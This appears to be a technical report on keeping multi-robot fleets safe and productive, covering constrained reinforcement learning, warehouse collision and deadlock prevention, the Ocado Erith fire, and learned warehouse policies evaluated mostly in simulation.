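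When three agents had to push a package past obstacles, the method still failed in most runs. With one obstacle, the team arrived without colliding in 35.6% of runs, five times as often as with MAPPO-Lagrangian, but with three obstacles only 3.5% of runs succeeded. The method must also calculate how a small change in an action would alter what happens afterwards, which is difficult when robots push or bump into objects.

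### Two quadrupeds and one load

For two robots that carry one load, a poor division can cost far more than the 5% in the example of the two carts. Lei and colleagues trained their two four-legged robots under one shared cost allowance. If it is $d$, robot $a$ gets $c_a$ and robot $b$ gets $d-c_a$. The algorithm scores the policies that result from a split by

$$F(c_a)=w_1J_R-w_2J_C,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weights chosen by the designer. It searches for the best split by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to recent scores and next tries the split with the largest expected improvement. Older scores drop out because the policies keep changing. Each robot then trains with its own multiplier and its own share of the allowance.

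Lei and colleagues compared this method with an equal split, with a version of MACPO that also searched for a split, and with two methods that put penalties in the reward. The simulated robots had to carry the load through a gate 1.5 metres wide, in 30 runs from random starting positions.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Searched split | 0% | 100% |
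| Equal split | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| MACPO with searched split | 0% | 6.7% |
| HAPPO with penalties | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| MAPPO with penalties | 90% | 10% |

The comparison with the equal split is the most informative because only the split differs. In 40% of the equal-split runs, the robots neither collided nor reached the goal. A split found by search was not enough by itself, since MACPO also used one and almost never reached the goal. Reaching the goal in 30 of 30 runs is a strong result against 16 of 30, though it is still compatible with a true success rate of about 90%.

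Lei and colleagues also ran the policy on two real Unitree Go2 robots with a 1.2-metre bar fixed between them. Motion-capture cameras supplied the robots' positions. The robots started side by side and moved into single file to pass a gate 1.2 metres wide. They also carried the bar through a corridor with a bend and scattered obstacles. Lei and colleagues do not report how many attempts they made, so these trials show that the policy can work on hardware but not how often it does.

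### Robots that freeze in doorways

Collision avoidance can stop a team even where there is room for everyone to pass in turn. *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) surveys navigation in doorways, hallways and other tight spaces. In a common method, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), each robot chooses the velocity closest to its preferred one that avoids its neighbours, assuming they will also act to avoid it. When two robots reach a doorway together from opposite sides, both do the same calculation and slow down. Like barrier filters, ORCA does not determine which should go first.

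Designers usually treat safety as a hard constraint and progress as a soft one. Chandra and colleagues note that in practice most robots stay still to remain safe.

The performance loss depends heavily on the floor plan. Dergachev and Yakovlev simulated 40 robots in two halls separated by a wall with three gaps, where every robot had to reach the opposite hall. In 250 set-ups, ORCA, a collision-avoidance method, never got all the robots to their goals. On a map with long obstacles and plenty of open space between them, ORCA did about as well as their improved method.

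The improved method looks for robots that have almost stopped. If a robot and one of its neighbours are both stuck, nearby robots exchange positions and goals, and each computes the same set of conflict-free routes for the group. They follow these routes and then return to ORCA. With this addition, all 40 robots reached their goals in 99% of set-ups. Dergachev and Yakovlev measured how often every robot arrived, so the gain was in completed tasks, although Chandra and colleagues describe it as a rise in "safety rate" from 15% to 99% in some tests.

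Simpler rules can also determine which robot goes first. A right-hand rule needs no negotiation but may make an urgent robot wait for an idle one. An auction can let the urgent robot go first, but others then have longer trips. Joint planning needs more information. Dergachev and Yakovlev assumed exact positions and perfect communication within three grid cells, which a rescue team would not have.

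### When a limit raises throughput

Tightening a limit only removes options, so it cannot raise the best achievable reward. The reward a team actually earns may still increase if the team would otherwise behave badly.

Suppose carts in the warehouse example brake at every near miss, and the fleet completes five fewer tasks each time. Throughput is then $100v-20v^2$ tasks per hour, which peaks at 125 when the speed is 2.5 m/s. If each cart drives at 4 m/s to finish its own trips sooner, the fleet completes 80 tasks per hour. A limit of 25 near misses per hour would slow the carts to 2.5 m/s and raise throughput by 45 tasks per hour.

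For a fleet that already drives at the best speed, any limit above 25 has a multiplier of zero, meaning that a small change to the limit would not affect performance. This follows from a general rule in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) that the multiplier is zero whenever the solution is strictly within the limit.

The quadrupeds show the same effect. Teams trained with penalties alone usually hit something, so they rarely delivered the load. Zheng and colleagues found a milder case with four simulated robots that had to stay within communication range of each other while passing through two gaps. Their constrained team reached its destination in 72% of runs, more often than the unconstrained team, because robots that stayed together bumped into fewer obstacles. The unconstrained team still earned more training reward, so the reward was an imperfect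 measure of the task.

Even where jams are a risk, a limit can reduce task performance. In the road network, the unconstrained team completed the most trips, although traffic slowed once the centre was overfull.

### A limit or a weight?

Designers disagree about whether to set a limit on near misses and let training find how heavily to weight them, or to set the weight and accept however many near misses result. If the model of the fleet is exact, both methods can give the same result. For example, a limit of 4 near misses and a weight of 12.5 tasks per near miss both give a speed of 1 m/s. The methods differ in which number someone has to choose and in what happens if that number is wrong.

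With a limit, an operator or regulator must decide how many near misses are tolerable. That is easier to judge, and to check afterwards, than how many tasks a near miss is worth, which somebody must decide when using a weighted sum. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a limit to energy. The designer sets the average power, and training finds the weight for each vehicle and task.

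Errors in the weight can have large effects. In the warehouse example, a weight of $\lambda$ leads to $625/\lambda^2$ near misses per hour, so halving it from 12.5 to 6.25 raises them from 4 to 16. Doubling the limit on near misses would only double them. Results also varied widely in the eight tasks measured by Spoor and colleagues, where fixed weights chosen for a limit of 25 produced average costs from 0.5 to 28.1. An automatically adjusted multiplier kept average costs between 19.9 and 27.8, although they slightly exceeded the limit on four tasks.

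Limits have a weakness too, because people often choose them arbitrarily, as Spoor and colleagues point out. Suppose a fleet would be acceptably safe with four near misses per hour, but a limit of one halves its throughput. The safety record will look excellent even though the limit is too strict. A limit that is too loose also does damage, because the team has no reason to avoid the near misses it is allowed, even if avoiding them would barely reduce throughput.

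The disagreement between supporters of weights and limits is sharpest when conditions change. If every trip starts to carry two orders instead of one, a fleet with a fixed weight doubles its speed and has four times as many near misses, while a fleet with a fixed limit keeps its speed. A limit is the better choice where people could be hurt, because a busy week is a poor reason to expose warehouse workers to more danger. A weight is adequate for scuffed bumpers and short delays. Its supporters can also argue that a greater benefit justifies more risk, and a rescue commander may well agree when the risk is losing a robot.

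An operator who sets a limit can still use the number of tasks lost per near miss prevented. If preventing one more near miss would mean 25 fewer tasks per hour, a wider aisle or better sensors may be a cheaper way to prevent it. The multiplier from training only roughly estimates this rate. In a simulated factory with a carbon limit, described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the multiplier settled at about 1.40 when the exact value was 1.20. Some training software, including Spoor and colleagues', also rescales rewards and costs, so its multiplier is not directly in tasks per near miss.

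## How do warehouse fleets prevent collisions and deadlocks?

Most warehouse fleets prevent collisions through central control rather than learned behaviour. A central computer decides which robot may use which part of the floor, and a robot moves only where it has permission. The difficulty is keeping the robots moving under this hard constraint, especially when some are late.

### Reserved zones

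In the simplest method, engineers divide the routes into zones or segments, and a robot must reserve each one before entering it, as in railway signalling. *A Traffic Management System for Large and Heterogeneous Vehicles* (Bonetti, Proia and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that the Italian company TecnoFerrari uses. Vehicles request the next segments of their path, and the computer handles requests first come, first served, refusing any segment where two vehicles could touch. Engineers add rules for corridors, machine entrances and junctions, such as which direction has right of way.

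Cao (2026), in *From Real-Time Planning to Reliable Execution*, notes that such rules are explicit and easy to certify. However, each zone must allow for the worst case, which wastes space on a crowded floor, and engineers must adapt the rules to every layout. Reservations alone also do not account for later moves, so two carts can reserve opposite ends of a corridor, drive in and deadlock in the middle.

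### Planning routes together

*Multi-agent path finding*, or MAPF, prevents such meetings by planning the robots' routes together. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Zahrádka, Mužíková and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form of the problem. The floor is a graph, a set of places with links between them. At each equal time step, a robot either waits or moves to a neighbouring place. The planner must get every robot to its goal without conflicts. In a *vertex conflict*, two robots occupy the same place at the same step. In a *swap conflict*, two neighbouring robots exchange places, so they would have to drive through each other.

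Finding the best set of routes is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast on every large case. Many fleets therefore use routes that are good but not necessarily optimal. In *prioritised planning*, the planner ranks the robots by a fixed or learned rule and plans the first robot's route as if it were alone. It then plans each later robot's route to avoid the earlier robots, which it treats as moving obstacles.

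Prioritised planning is fast but can miss solutions. Suppose an aisle has five cells, numbered 1 to 5, with a side bay at cell 3. Robot A must go from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot B from cell 5 to cell 1. If A plans first, it drives straight through and reaches cell 3 after two steps. B also needs two steps to reach cell 3, so it cannot enter the bay before A arrives, and the planner finds no route for it. Planning B first fails in the same way. The robots could pass if B waited while A pulled into the bay, but A would never take that detour when planning as if it were alone.

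*Conflict-based search* does find the bay. It plans each robot's route separately and looks for the first conflict. It then makes two copies of the plan. One bars A from the place of conflict at that time, the other bars B, and the barred robot is replanned in each. The search repeats this with whichever copy has the least total travel time until that copy has no conflicts. When many robots are close together, the number of copies can grow very quickly.

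### Replanning every second

New tasks keep arriving in a warehouse, so every plan soon goes out of date. Bonetti and colleagues' system uses conflict-based search to replan every second, normally planning at least 30 seconds ahead, and further if computing time allows. If a vehicle would still be in a narrow corridor at the end of that period, the system extends the plan until the vehicle is out.

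The extra planning for corridors matters because a plan with no conflicts for 30 seconds can still leave two vehicles facing each other. Bonetti and colleagues tested this with a simpler version of the planner that looked further ahead only for corridors. In runs of about ten hours on a small, narrow plant layout, switching off the corridor rule raised the number of deadlocks from 5 to 17 and cut throughput from 201 to 184 tasks per hour.

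They also compared the full system with TecnoFerrari's reservation rules and with a version that resolved conflicts only by trying different priority orders. The table gives tasks per hour, with the number of deadlocks in brackets.

| Method | Small plant, 5 vehicles | Medium plant, 10 vehicles | Large one-way plant, 20 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservation rules | 188 (4) | 255 (5) | 338 (1) |
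| Priority orders | 196 (7) | 258 (11) | 338 (2) |
| Conflict-based search | 208 (3) | 283 (4) | 341 (1) |

The throughput figures exclude time that vehicles spent in deadlocks the system could not clear. This favours the reservation rules and the priority orders, which had no way to clear deadlocks, over the full system, which cleared all but one of its own.

Better planning could not make up for too many vehicles. With seven vehicles instead of five, the small plant completed only 189 tasks per hour and had eight deadlocks, two of which the system could not clear. With twelve vehicles in the medium plant, the planner found a valid plan in time in only 29% of attempts.

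### One-way aisles for 1,000 robots

In the large plant, where traffic already ran one way, better planning made almost no difference. *TRACS* (Erande and Tiwari, 2026) also relies on one-way traffic. It gives parallel aisles alternating directions, so robots cannot meet head-on or swap places there. Each robot then plans its route without regard to the others. As the robots move, a scheduler limits how many may be in each aisle and controls which robots enter each junction. Dead-end aisles have to stay two-way, so the scheduler lets robots use them in only one direction at a time.

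In a simulation, all 1,000 robots reached their goals. TRACS planned the routes in 42.7 seconds, compared with 629.8 seconds for prioritised planning and 77.5 seconds for LaCAM, a fast recent planner. The last robot arrived after 182 steps, only five later than with prioritised planning. TRACS may be faster partly because it leaves conflicts to the scheduler, while prioritised planning settles them in advance. One-way aisles force detours, which matter most on trips of fewer than 20 cells. On longer trips, routes were typically within a few percent of the shortest.

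Robots can still deadlock in one-way aisles. If the four aisles around a block are full and the robot at the front of each needs to turn into the next, none of them can move. No robot got stuck this way in the 1,000-robot test, but Erande and Tiwari leave unexpected delays and real warehouses to future work.

### Robot A is 20 seconds late

Warehouse robots are often delayed, for example when a wheel slips or a safety scanner stops a vehicle because somebody has left a box in the aisle. A delay can cause a collision even if every robot follows its planned route, because the routes may only be safe at the planned times. Suppose the plan sends robot A over a crossing at second 10 and robot B at second 30, and each needs 4 seconds to cross. This leaves the crossing empty for 16 seconds between them. If A arrives 20 seconds late, it enters at the same time as B, and they collide.

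Planners can add a buffer that keeps routes free of conflicts as long as no robot is more than a set number of steps late. A larger buffer makes the routes slower, and a long enough delay will still exceed it.

A *precedence graph* instead keeps the order of movements in a plan but drops their clock times. Zahrádka and colleagues use a version called the action dependency graph, in which each point is one movement by one robot. An arrow from one movement to another means that the later one may start only after the earlier one has finished. Arrows connect each robot's own movements in sequence. When two robots use the same place, an arrow also runs from the first robot's movement out of it to the second robot's movement into it. Robots report each movement they finish, and the computer lets a robot start a movement once all the movements that must come before it are finished.

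The graph also predicts how a delay will spread. If $t_s$ is the time a movement starts, $t_c$ the time it finishes and $t_x$ how long it takes, then

$$t_s(a')=\max_{a\to a'}t_c(a),\qquad t_c(a')=t_s(a')+t_x(a').$$

B can enter the crossing only after it finishes its own approach, at second 30, and A leaves the crossing, at second 34. B therefore starts at second 34 and finishes at second 38, four seconds late but without a collision. A longer delay would make B wait longer but would not make the crossing unsafe.

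The graph can also make robots wait unnecessarily. If B had been due at second 15, it would have stood at an empty crossing for 19 seconds, until A had passed. Any robot due after B would have waited too, and Zahrádka and colleagues warn that one delay can spread through the whole fleet in this way.

It would be quicker to let B go first. Cao's system, SCALE, can reverse the order of two robots if neither has started the movements in question. In simulations with 50 robots and random delays, this cut the average time to finish from 793 to 648 seconds.

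Bonetti and colleagues use reservations to protect vehicles from others that arrive late. Each vehicle reserves the next few seconds of its planned route and cannot reserve a segment that conflicts with another vehicle's reservation. Reserving up to 10 seconds ahead instead of 6 cut throughput in the small plant from 208 to 199 tasks per hour, because a delayed vehicle kept the others off more of the floor.

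### Three robots in a cycle

Carelessly changing the order in which robots use crossings can cause a deadlock. Suppose robot A drives over crossing Z and then X, robot B over X and then Y, and robot C over Y and then Z. The plan lets A go before B at X, B before C at Y, and A before C at Z. A is late, so a dispatcher lets C go first at Z. Now A waits for C at Z, C waits for B at Y, and B waits for A at X, so none of them can proceed.

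Now A waits at Z for C. C has not reached Z, because it is waiting at Y for B, and B is waiting at X for A. All three crossings are empty, and no robot may move. In the graph, with each arrow meaning "must finish before", the movements form a cycle:

$$A_Z\to A_X\to B_X\to B_Y\to C_Y\to C_Z\to A_Z.$$

The dispatcher should have let B go ahead of A as well. B would then cross X and Y, C would cross Y and Z, and A would follow. SCALE looks for such combinations by choosing all the nearby orders together and requiring every movement to start after its predecessors finish. In a cycle, a movement would have to start after its own finish, so SCALE can never choose one.

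A different kind of cycle arises when each of three robots stands where the next one wants to go. A plan can move all three at once without any vertex or swap conflict. Robots following a precedence graph cannot carry out that plan, because each must wait until the one ahead has left. Zahrádka and colleagues therefore accept only plans in which no robot enters a place that another occupied one step earlier.

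Bonetti and colleagues let some deadlocks form and then clear them. Their software builds a graph of which vehicle is waiting for which, searches it for cycles, and reroutes the vehicles in each cycle and any stuck behind them. If the layout offers no detour, a person has to drive the vehicles apart by hand.

### Why an acyclic graph is safe

Cao proves the guarantee for robots of different shapes and sizes. This matters because a forklift more than 2 metres long can hit a neighbour while turning, even if the two never occupy the same point on the map. For each movement $a$, let $W(a)$ be the whole floor area that the robot's body sweeps over, plus a safety margin. Movements $a$ and $b$ of different robots conflict if these areas overlap,

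$$W(a)\cap W(b)\neq\emptyset,$$

or if they would cause a vertex or swap conflict. The graph has an arrow between every two conflicting movements.

If two movements cover overlapping areas, one must finish before the other starts, so the robots cannot collide. Movements whose areas do not overlap can happen at the same time.

They cannot deadlock either. The graph has finitely many movements and no cycles, so tracing back from any waiting movement through its unfinished predecessors must end at a movement that has none. That movement is either under way or free to start. Once it finishes, the same reasoning applies to the remaining movements until all are finished.

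No averages or probabilities enter this argument, but it does depend on several assumptions:

- Each robot stays inside the area that the model gives to its movement, and stops where its permission ends.
- The computer knows which robot is where, and a robot reports a movement as finished only when it is.
- Every delay eventually ends.
- The graph includes everything that moves on the floor, so people must keep out or have separate protection.
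- The planner supplies a conflict-free plan to begin with, and later changes of order never create a cycle.

A lost message does less harm than a false one. Robot B waits too long if it never receives the report that robot A has left the crossing, but it drives into A's forks if A reports that it has left while they are still in the crossing.

### Three days with 100 robots

Cao tested SCALE in a working warehouse, where 100 robots of mixed types completed about 30,000 tasks in three days. SCALE updated its schedule every 10 seconds, and route planning took 0.7 to 1.8 seconds of each interval. The system gives each robot only a short stretch of its route at a time, so it can revise the rest as conditions change.

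Planning with the robots' true shapes is slow. SCALE speeds it up by recording which points on the map each movement covers and comparing those records instead of the robots' outlines. On 10,000 planning problems with 2 to 20 robots, SCALE solved 90% within half a second, while comparing outlines solved 23%. A planner that treated the robots as points solved nearly all of them, but forklifts following its routes could have hit each other. When SCALE finds no plan in time, it splits the group into smaller ones, plans a shorter distance ahead and tries again.

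Cao reports three days of operation, covering 30,000 tasks, without collisions or deadlocks. This is good evidence that the method works at this scale, but it cannot show that collisions are extremely rare. If tasks are independent, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about one per 10,000 tasks, or one a day for this fleet. The proof is a stronger reason to expect fewer collisions, as long as its assumptions hold in the warehouse.

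No other system ran in that warehouse for comparison. SCALE's reported throughput advantage of more than 30% comes from a separate simulation of 300 robots working for three days with random delays, including two-minute stops. SCALE mostly completed 40 to 55 tasks per minute. CAEH, an earlier system by Bonetti and colleagues, averaged about 30% less and needed several interventions to clear conflicts it could not solve.

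A third system, GNGW, reserves groups of neighbouring points and has robots give way locally. It reached about 35 tasks per minute, but throughput began to collapse after about 30 hours as deadlocks accumulated, which a ten-hour test would not have shown. By hour 42, the system had almost stopped.

### Four interventions in 45 minutes

Robinson, Ramtoula and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Planning and Control from CCTV Camera Networks in a Real Warehouse*, tested a fleet whose positions were much less certain. They removed the sensors from four robots and steered them over Wi-Fi, using images from 30 cameras above six aisles. The system planned the robots' paths in priority order and replanned two or more together only if that failed. Where two cameras' views overlapped, it let only one robot in at a time, much like a reserved zone.

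In 45 minutes, the robots completed 76 missions and covered 1.3 kilometres. Planning took about 14 milliseconds per route, and priority order resolved almost every conflict, partly because the four robots had plenty of space. People still had to intervene four times, or about once every 19 missions.

The interventions at minutes 10 and 17 followed collisions in which a robot failed to follow the tightest curve in its planned path. Keeping the planned areas apart gives no protection when a robot leaves its own area. In terms of Cao's proof, the real $W(a)$ was larger than the one in the model. Robinson and colleagues adjusted the robot's controller after the second collision, and the problem did not return. A wider margin would also have helped, but it would have taken up more floor space.

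At minute 37, the software briefly misidentified one robot as another. A precedence graph relies on correct records of which robot has finished which movement, so this kind of error could let the wrong robot proceed. In this case, the system stopped receiving valid position updates and halted the robot before it hit anything.

The intervention at minute 41 came as a robot crossed an area with few examples in the training data. The software misjudged which way the robot was facing, and the controller again halted it. Halting avoided a collision in both cases, but it broke the assumption that every delay ends, because a person had to get the robot moving again.

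Robinson and colleagues describe the system as a prototype and expect a production version to avoid all four problems easily. That seems plausible for the curve, which they fixed during the test. Recognition errors may be harder to eliminate, because the training data would have to cover the whole floor and each new robot.

### The fire at Erith

A collision between robots can cause serious damage. On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at a warehouse in Erith, south-east London, where the online grocer Ocado uses robots that run on a grid. Around 100 firefighters with 15 fire engines took more than 13 hours to bring it under control, according to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021). Around 800 staff had left before the crews arrived, and nobody was reported hurt.

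Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire at the centre to a collision of three robots on the grid. According to Ocado Group's *Annual Report and Accounts 2021*, an independent report in October 2021 also found that a collision started the fire. It called the collision "highly unusual and unlikely" and the only one with such an outcome in billions of moves by that series of robot. Ocado estimated the damage and related costs at about £10 million and the operating losses at another £10 million, before insurance.

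It is well established that the collision caused the fire, but the cause of the collision is not public. Ocado mentions only "a specific set of circumstances", so outsiders cannot tell whether the route planner, the radio link or a mechanical fault was to blame. Ocado modified the robots afterwards and states that its newer series could not collide in this way. This suggests that the robots' design played a part, but does not rule out other causes.

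Ingenia's *Hives of activity* describes the robots at Erith passing each other at 8 metres per second with less than 10 millimetres between them, while the control system contacts each robot ten times a second. A robot at that speed travels 0.8 metres between contacts, so the plan is safe only if each robot follows its path very accurately.

One such collision in billions of moves would satisfy almost any limit on the average number of collisions. But such a limit doesn't account for the size of the loss, which depended on whether the fire spread. A fire in 2019 had destroyed Ocado's whole Andover warehouse. The Erith fire damaged less than 1% of the grid, which Ocado credits to fire-containment measures, many of them added after a safety review in 2019.

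## What do learned policies decide in warehouses?

Learned policies in warehouses mostly decide which robot goes first, which station handles a container, or which exit chute serves a destination. Conventional software still enforces the hard constraints. A fleet can therefore benefit from learned policies without relying on them to prevent collisions. Nearly all the evidence for such benefits comes from simulators.

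### Who plans first

Prioritised planning finds the robots' routes one at a time, so a poor order can leave later robots with long detours or no route at all. With 120 robots, there are about 10<sup>199</sup> possible orders. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, trained a neural network to choose among them. The work is a collaboration between MIT and the warehouse-automation company Symbotic, which helped to fund it. Their system, RL-RH-PP, replans every five time steps:

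1. The software finds each robot's shortest route to its goals, ignoring the other robots.
2. The network takes these routes as input and ranks the robots one by one. It samples from learned probabilities, so repeating the step gives different orders. The main tests used five.
3. For each order, a planner looks for routes that avoid all higher-ranked robots for the next 20 steps.
4. The software keeps the order with the lowest score, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i(e_i+100\,s_i)$. Here $N$ is the number of robots, $e_i$ is the length of robot $i$'s route, and $s_i$ is 1 if the planner found no route for it and 0 otherwise.
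5. Any robot still without a route takes its shortest one, and a repair program makes robots wait wherever two would conflict.

Training penalised the network for the distance the robots still had to travel, for each robot that stood still for all five steps, and for each robot that had no route. The planner and the repair program, not these penalties, enforce the hard constraint, so a badly trained network would slow the fleet down but would not cause collisions.

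Repair does not guarantee progress. If several robots stand in a ring and each needs to move into the next one's place, repair can keep them waiting indefinitely. It also would not help the two robots in the five-cell aisle with a side bay, where planning fails in either order. Zheng, Ma and colleagues report that such deadlocks were uncommon in their tests.

The learned orders often needed repair. In a layout modelled on an Amazon warehouse, 60% of the learned orders for 120 robots left at least one robot without a route, compared with 88% of the random ones. In a layout modelled on a Symbotic warehouse, which has narrow cross-aisles and obstacles on 57% of the floor, the figures were 97% and 99%, so collision avoidance there depended on the repair program at almost every replan.

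The table shows how many tasks each robot completed in 800 simulated steps. WPPL won a 2023 competition for fleet planners. PIBT plans only one step at a time, and priority-based search uses trial and error to find a good order of priority among the robots.

| Method | Amazon-style, 80 robots | Amazon-style, 120 robots | Symbotic-style, 80 robots | Symbotic-style, 120 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
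| Learned orders | 31.8 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 11.3 |
| Random orders | 30.9 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 8.2 |
| WPPL | 29.7 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| PIBT | 21.2 | 16.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Priority-based search | 22.1 | 3.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 |

Zheng, Ma and colleagues report an average gain of 25% over random ordering. The gains ranged from 3%, with 80 robots in the Amazon-style layout and five orders per replan, to 80%, with 120 robots in the Symbotic-style layout and one order per replan. The gain over WPPL varied less, from 7% to 13%. Priority-based search did best with 80 robots in the Symbotic-style layout, but in heavier traffic it could not finish within its limit of one second per replan.

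An operator can also choose how many robots to run. When each method used the fleet size and planning period that suited it best, learned orders beat the next-best method by 6% in the Amazon-style layout and 4% in the Symbotic-style one. These smaller figures are a better guide to what a well-run warehouse might gain.

The network learned to give priority to robots stuck deep in a jam. Robots at the edge then backed away from their own goals to let the others out. In one run, the software used random priority orders until congestion built up, then switched to learned ones, and the jam cleared.

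All these tests were simulations in which the robots moved in step and none ran late. A real fleet would need something like a precedence graph to keep the plan safe when robots are delayed. The trained network works with different numbers of robots and rearranged aisles, but only on maps of the same size as in training.

### Forecasting warehouse traffic

Amazon has trained models on far more data, but to predict movements rather than choose them. *DEEPFLEET* (2025), by Amazon Robotics, describes four neural networks trained on recorded movements from the company's warehouses. They differ mainly in how they represent the floor:

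- The robot-centric model predicts each robot's next action from its recent history and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots.
- The robot-floor model also predicts actions, but gives every robot information about the whole floor.
- The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which each location is a pixel, and predicts the next picture.
- The graph-floor model treats the floor as a network of linked locations and passes information along the links.

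Amazon tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that it had left out of training. Each model predicted the next 60 seconds of traffic.

| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Congestion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 0.7 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
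| Graph-floor | 13 million | 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted and real paths after the best alignment in time, so a robot that takes the right path too early or too late adds less to the error than it would without alignment. The congestion error is the relative error in the predicted share of travel time that robots lose because of one another. If the real share is 20%, an error of 3.4% means the prediction was about 19.3% or 20.7%.

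The robot-centric model was the most accurate on most measures. The models differ too much in size and training data for the comparison to isolate the effect of their designs, but the graph-floor model did well for its size. Amazon concluded that a model uses its capacity more efficiently when it works from local information than when it takes in the whole floor for every robot.

An error of 8.7 metres is far too large for keeping robots apart, though the model may still be useful for forecasting jams. The test also could not show whether the model would avoid collisions, because the software that turns predicted actions into movements makes each robot reserve the locations it needs and wait if any are taken. The simulated robots therefore stay apart even when the model's predictions conflict.

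Amazon has said that DeepFleet improves its fleet's travel efficiency by 10%. The DeepFleet paper does not support that figure, because it evaluates only predictions and includes no trial in which a forecast changed a robot's route. It presents congestion forecasting and adaptive routing as applications still to be developed. The models learn to imitate the traffic that Amazon's existing software produces, so accurate imitation alone would not make the fleet faster.

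### Sharing containers between people and robots

Some warehouse limits concern workloads rather than movements. Amazon stores many goods in containers called totes and regularly moves items from partly filled totes into others to free up space. Sengupta, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers*, trained a policy to organise this work. In their model, people can safely handle every item but robots can handle only some. For each tote in turn, the policy either leaves it alone or sends it to a human or robotic station to be emptied or filled.

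The aim is to empty as many totes per hour as possible under four limits. Two cap the queues at the human and robotic stations, a third caps the number of large totes on the floor, and the fourth sets a minimum ratio of totes being emptied to totes being filled.

Training is a repeated game between a "learner" and a "regulator". In each round, the regulator sets a Lagrange multiplier for each limit, and the learner trains a policy to do as well as possible under those multipliers. The regulator then adjusts the multipliers for the next round. The theory guarantees that a random mixture of the policies from all rounds approximately meets the limits on average, but a single policy from the mixture may break them. For example, one policy could overload the human stations and another could leave them idle, even though the average load would be acceptable.

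In practice, training regularly produced single policies that met all four limits. Sengupta and colleagues compared one of them with an unconstrained policy and with random choices:

| Policy | Totes emptied per hour | Room left under the human-station limit |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 20.5 | 83 |
| Unconstrained | 61.8 | −563 |
| Random | 9.2 | −33 |

The constrained policy produced two-thirds less than the unconstrained policy, but some of this loss was unnecessary because it stayed below every limit. If the warehouse used the unconstrained policy in one run out of eight, it would still meet all four limits on average, and output would rise by a quarter, to about 25.7 totes per hour. But in that run, the queues at the human stations would far exceed their limit. Staff have to work through each day's queue, not the average one, so using the constrained policy in every run is the better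 choice despite its lower output.

The results come from an abstract simulator, and Sengupta and colleagues report no deployment.

### Chutes for an unpredictable day

In Amazon's sorting warehouses, robots carry parcels to chutes, each assigned to one destination. If a destination has too few chutes, its surplus parcels must go round again. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to reassign chutes during the day as they become free.

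Each destination is an agent that can receive up to ten new chutes at a time. A network estimates the value $Q_i(a_i)$ of giving destination $i$ a number $a_i$ of new chutes. If $M$ chutes are free, an optimisation program then solves

$$\max_{a_1,\dots,a_N}\ \sum_i Q_i(a_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i a_i\le M.$$

Suppose three chutes are free. For destination A, one chute is worth 5, two are worth 8 and three are worth 9. For destination B, the values are 4, 6 and 7. Considered alone, each destination would get all three chutes. The program gives two to A and one to B, for a total value of 12. The budget is a hard constraint because the program never allocates more chutes than there are, even if the network's estimates are poor.

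The second difficulty is that demand varies. A policy trained on one year's parcels did worse on the patterns of other years. Liu and colleagues therefore sorted four years of data into 21 groups of similar weeks and trained the policy against whichever group gave the lowest expected reward for each decision:

$$\min_{g\in\{1,\dots,21\}}\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_g}\big[r(s,a;X)\big].$$

Here $X$ is the day's pattern of parcels, $P_g$ is the distribution of patterns in group $g$, and $r$ is the reward for choosing allocation $a$ in state $s$. Checking all 21 groups at every step made training take about 924 hours, so a second network learned to predict the worst group.

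In a simulated warehouse with 187 chutes and 120 destinations, the robust policy cut the share of parcels that had to go round again by an average of 80% and raised throughput by 5.6%. The comparison policy had trained on only one year of data, so some of the gain may come from more varied training. In a smaller simulation that controlled for this, both policies trained on the same nine demand patterns, and the share of recirculated parcels fell from 2.16% to 0.56%. Training on randomly chosen patterns, rather than the worst ones, lowered it only to 1.56%, so preparing for the worst case accounted for most of the improvement.

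The method assumes that the total number of parcels per day stays the same. It prepares the policy for changes in where parcels are going and when they arrive, but not for a day with twice as many parcels. Liu and colleagues tested it only in simulation and report no deployment.

### Policies written as program code

A learned policy can be an ordinary program instead of a neural network. In *POLICY SEARCH IN CODE SPACE FOR MULTI-AGENT PATHFINDING*, Eder, Emmanouil and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write a fleet's traffic software, which uses no AI model while the robots work. Under human direction, the agents repeatedly changed the code, ran it in a simulator and studied what went wrong.

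The resulting program, CGAR, has one layer that proposes movements and another that decides which ones to allow. The second layer relies on a set of *core nodes*, places where robots can stand without overlapping. There are more core nodes than robots, so once every robot is on one, the fleet can rearrange itself like the tiles of a sliding puzzle. CGAR allows a new movement only under two conditions:

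- The space that the robot sweeps through does not overlap with any other movement in progress or with any robot standing still.
- Afterwards, a plan still exists for returning every robot to the core nodes.

The first condition prevents collisions even if a movement takes longer than expected, because no other robot may enter that space in the meantime. The second prevents permanent deadlock. If the oldest unfinished trip takes too long, CGAR pauses normal traffic, returns the robots to the core nodes and moves the others out of the delayed robot's way until it reaches its goal.

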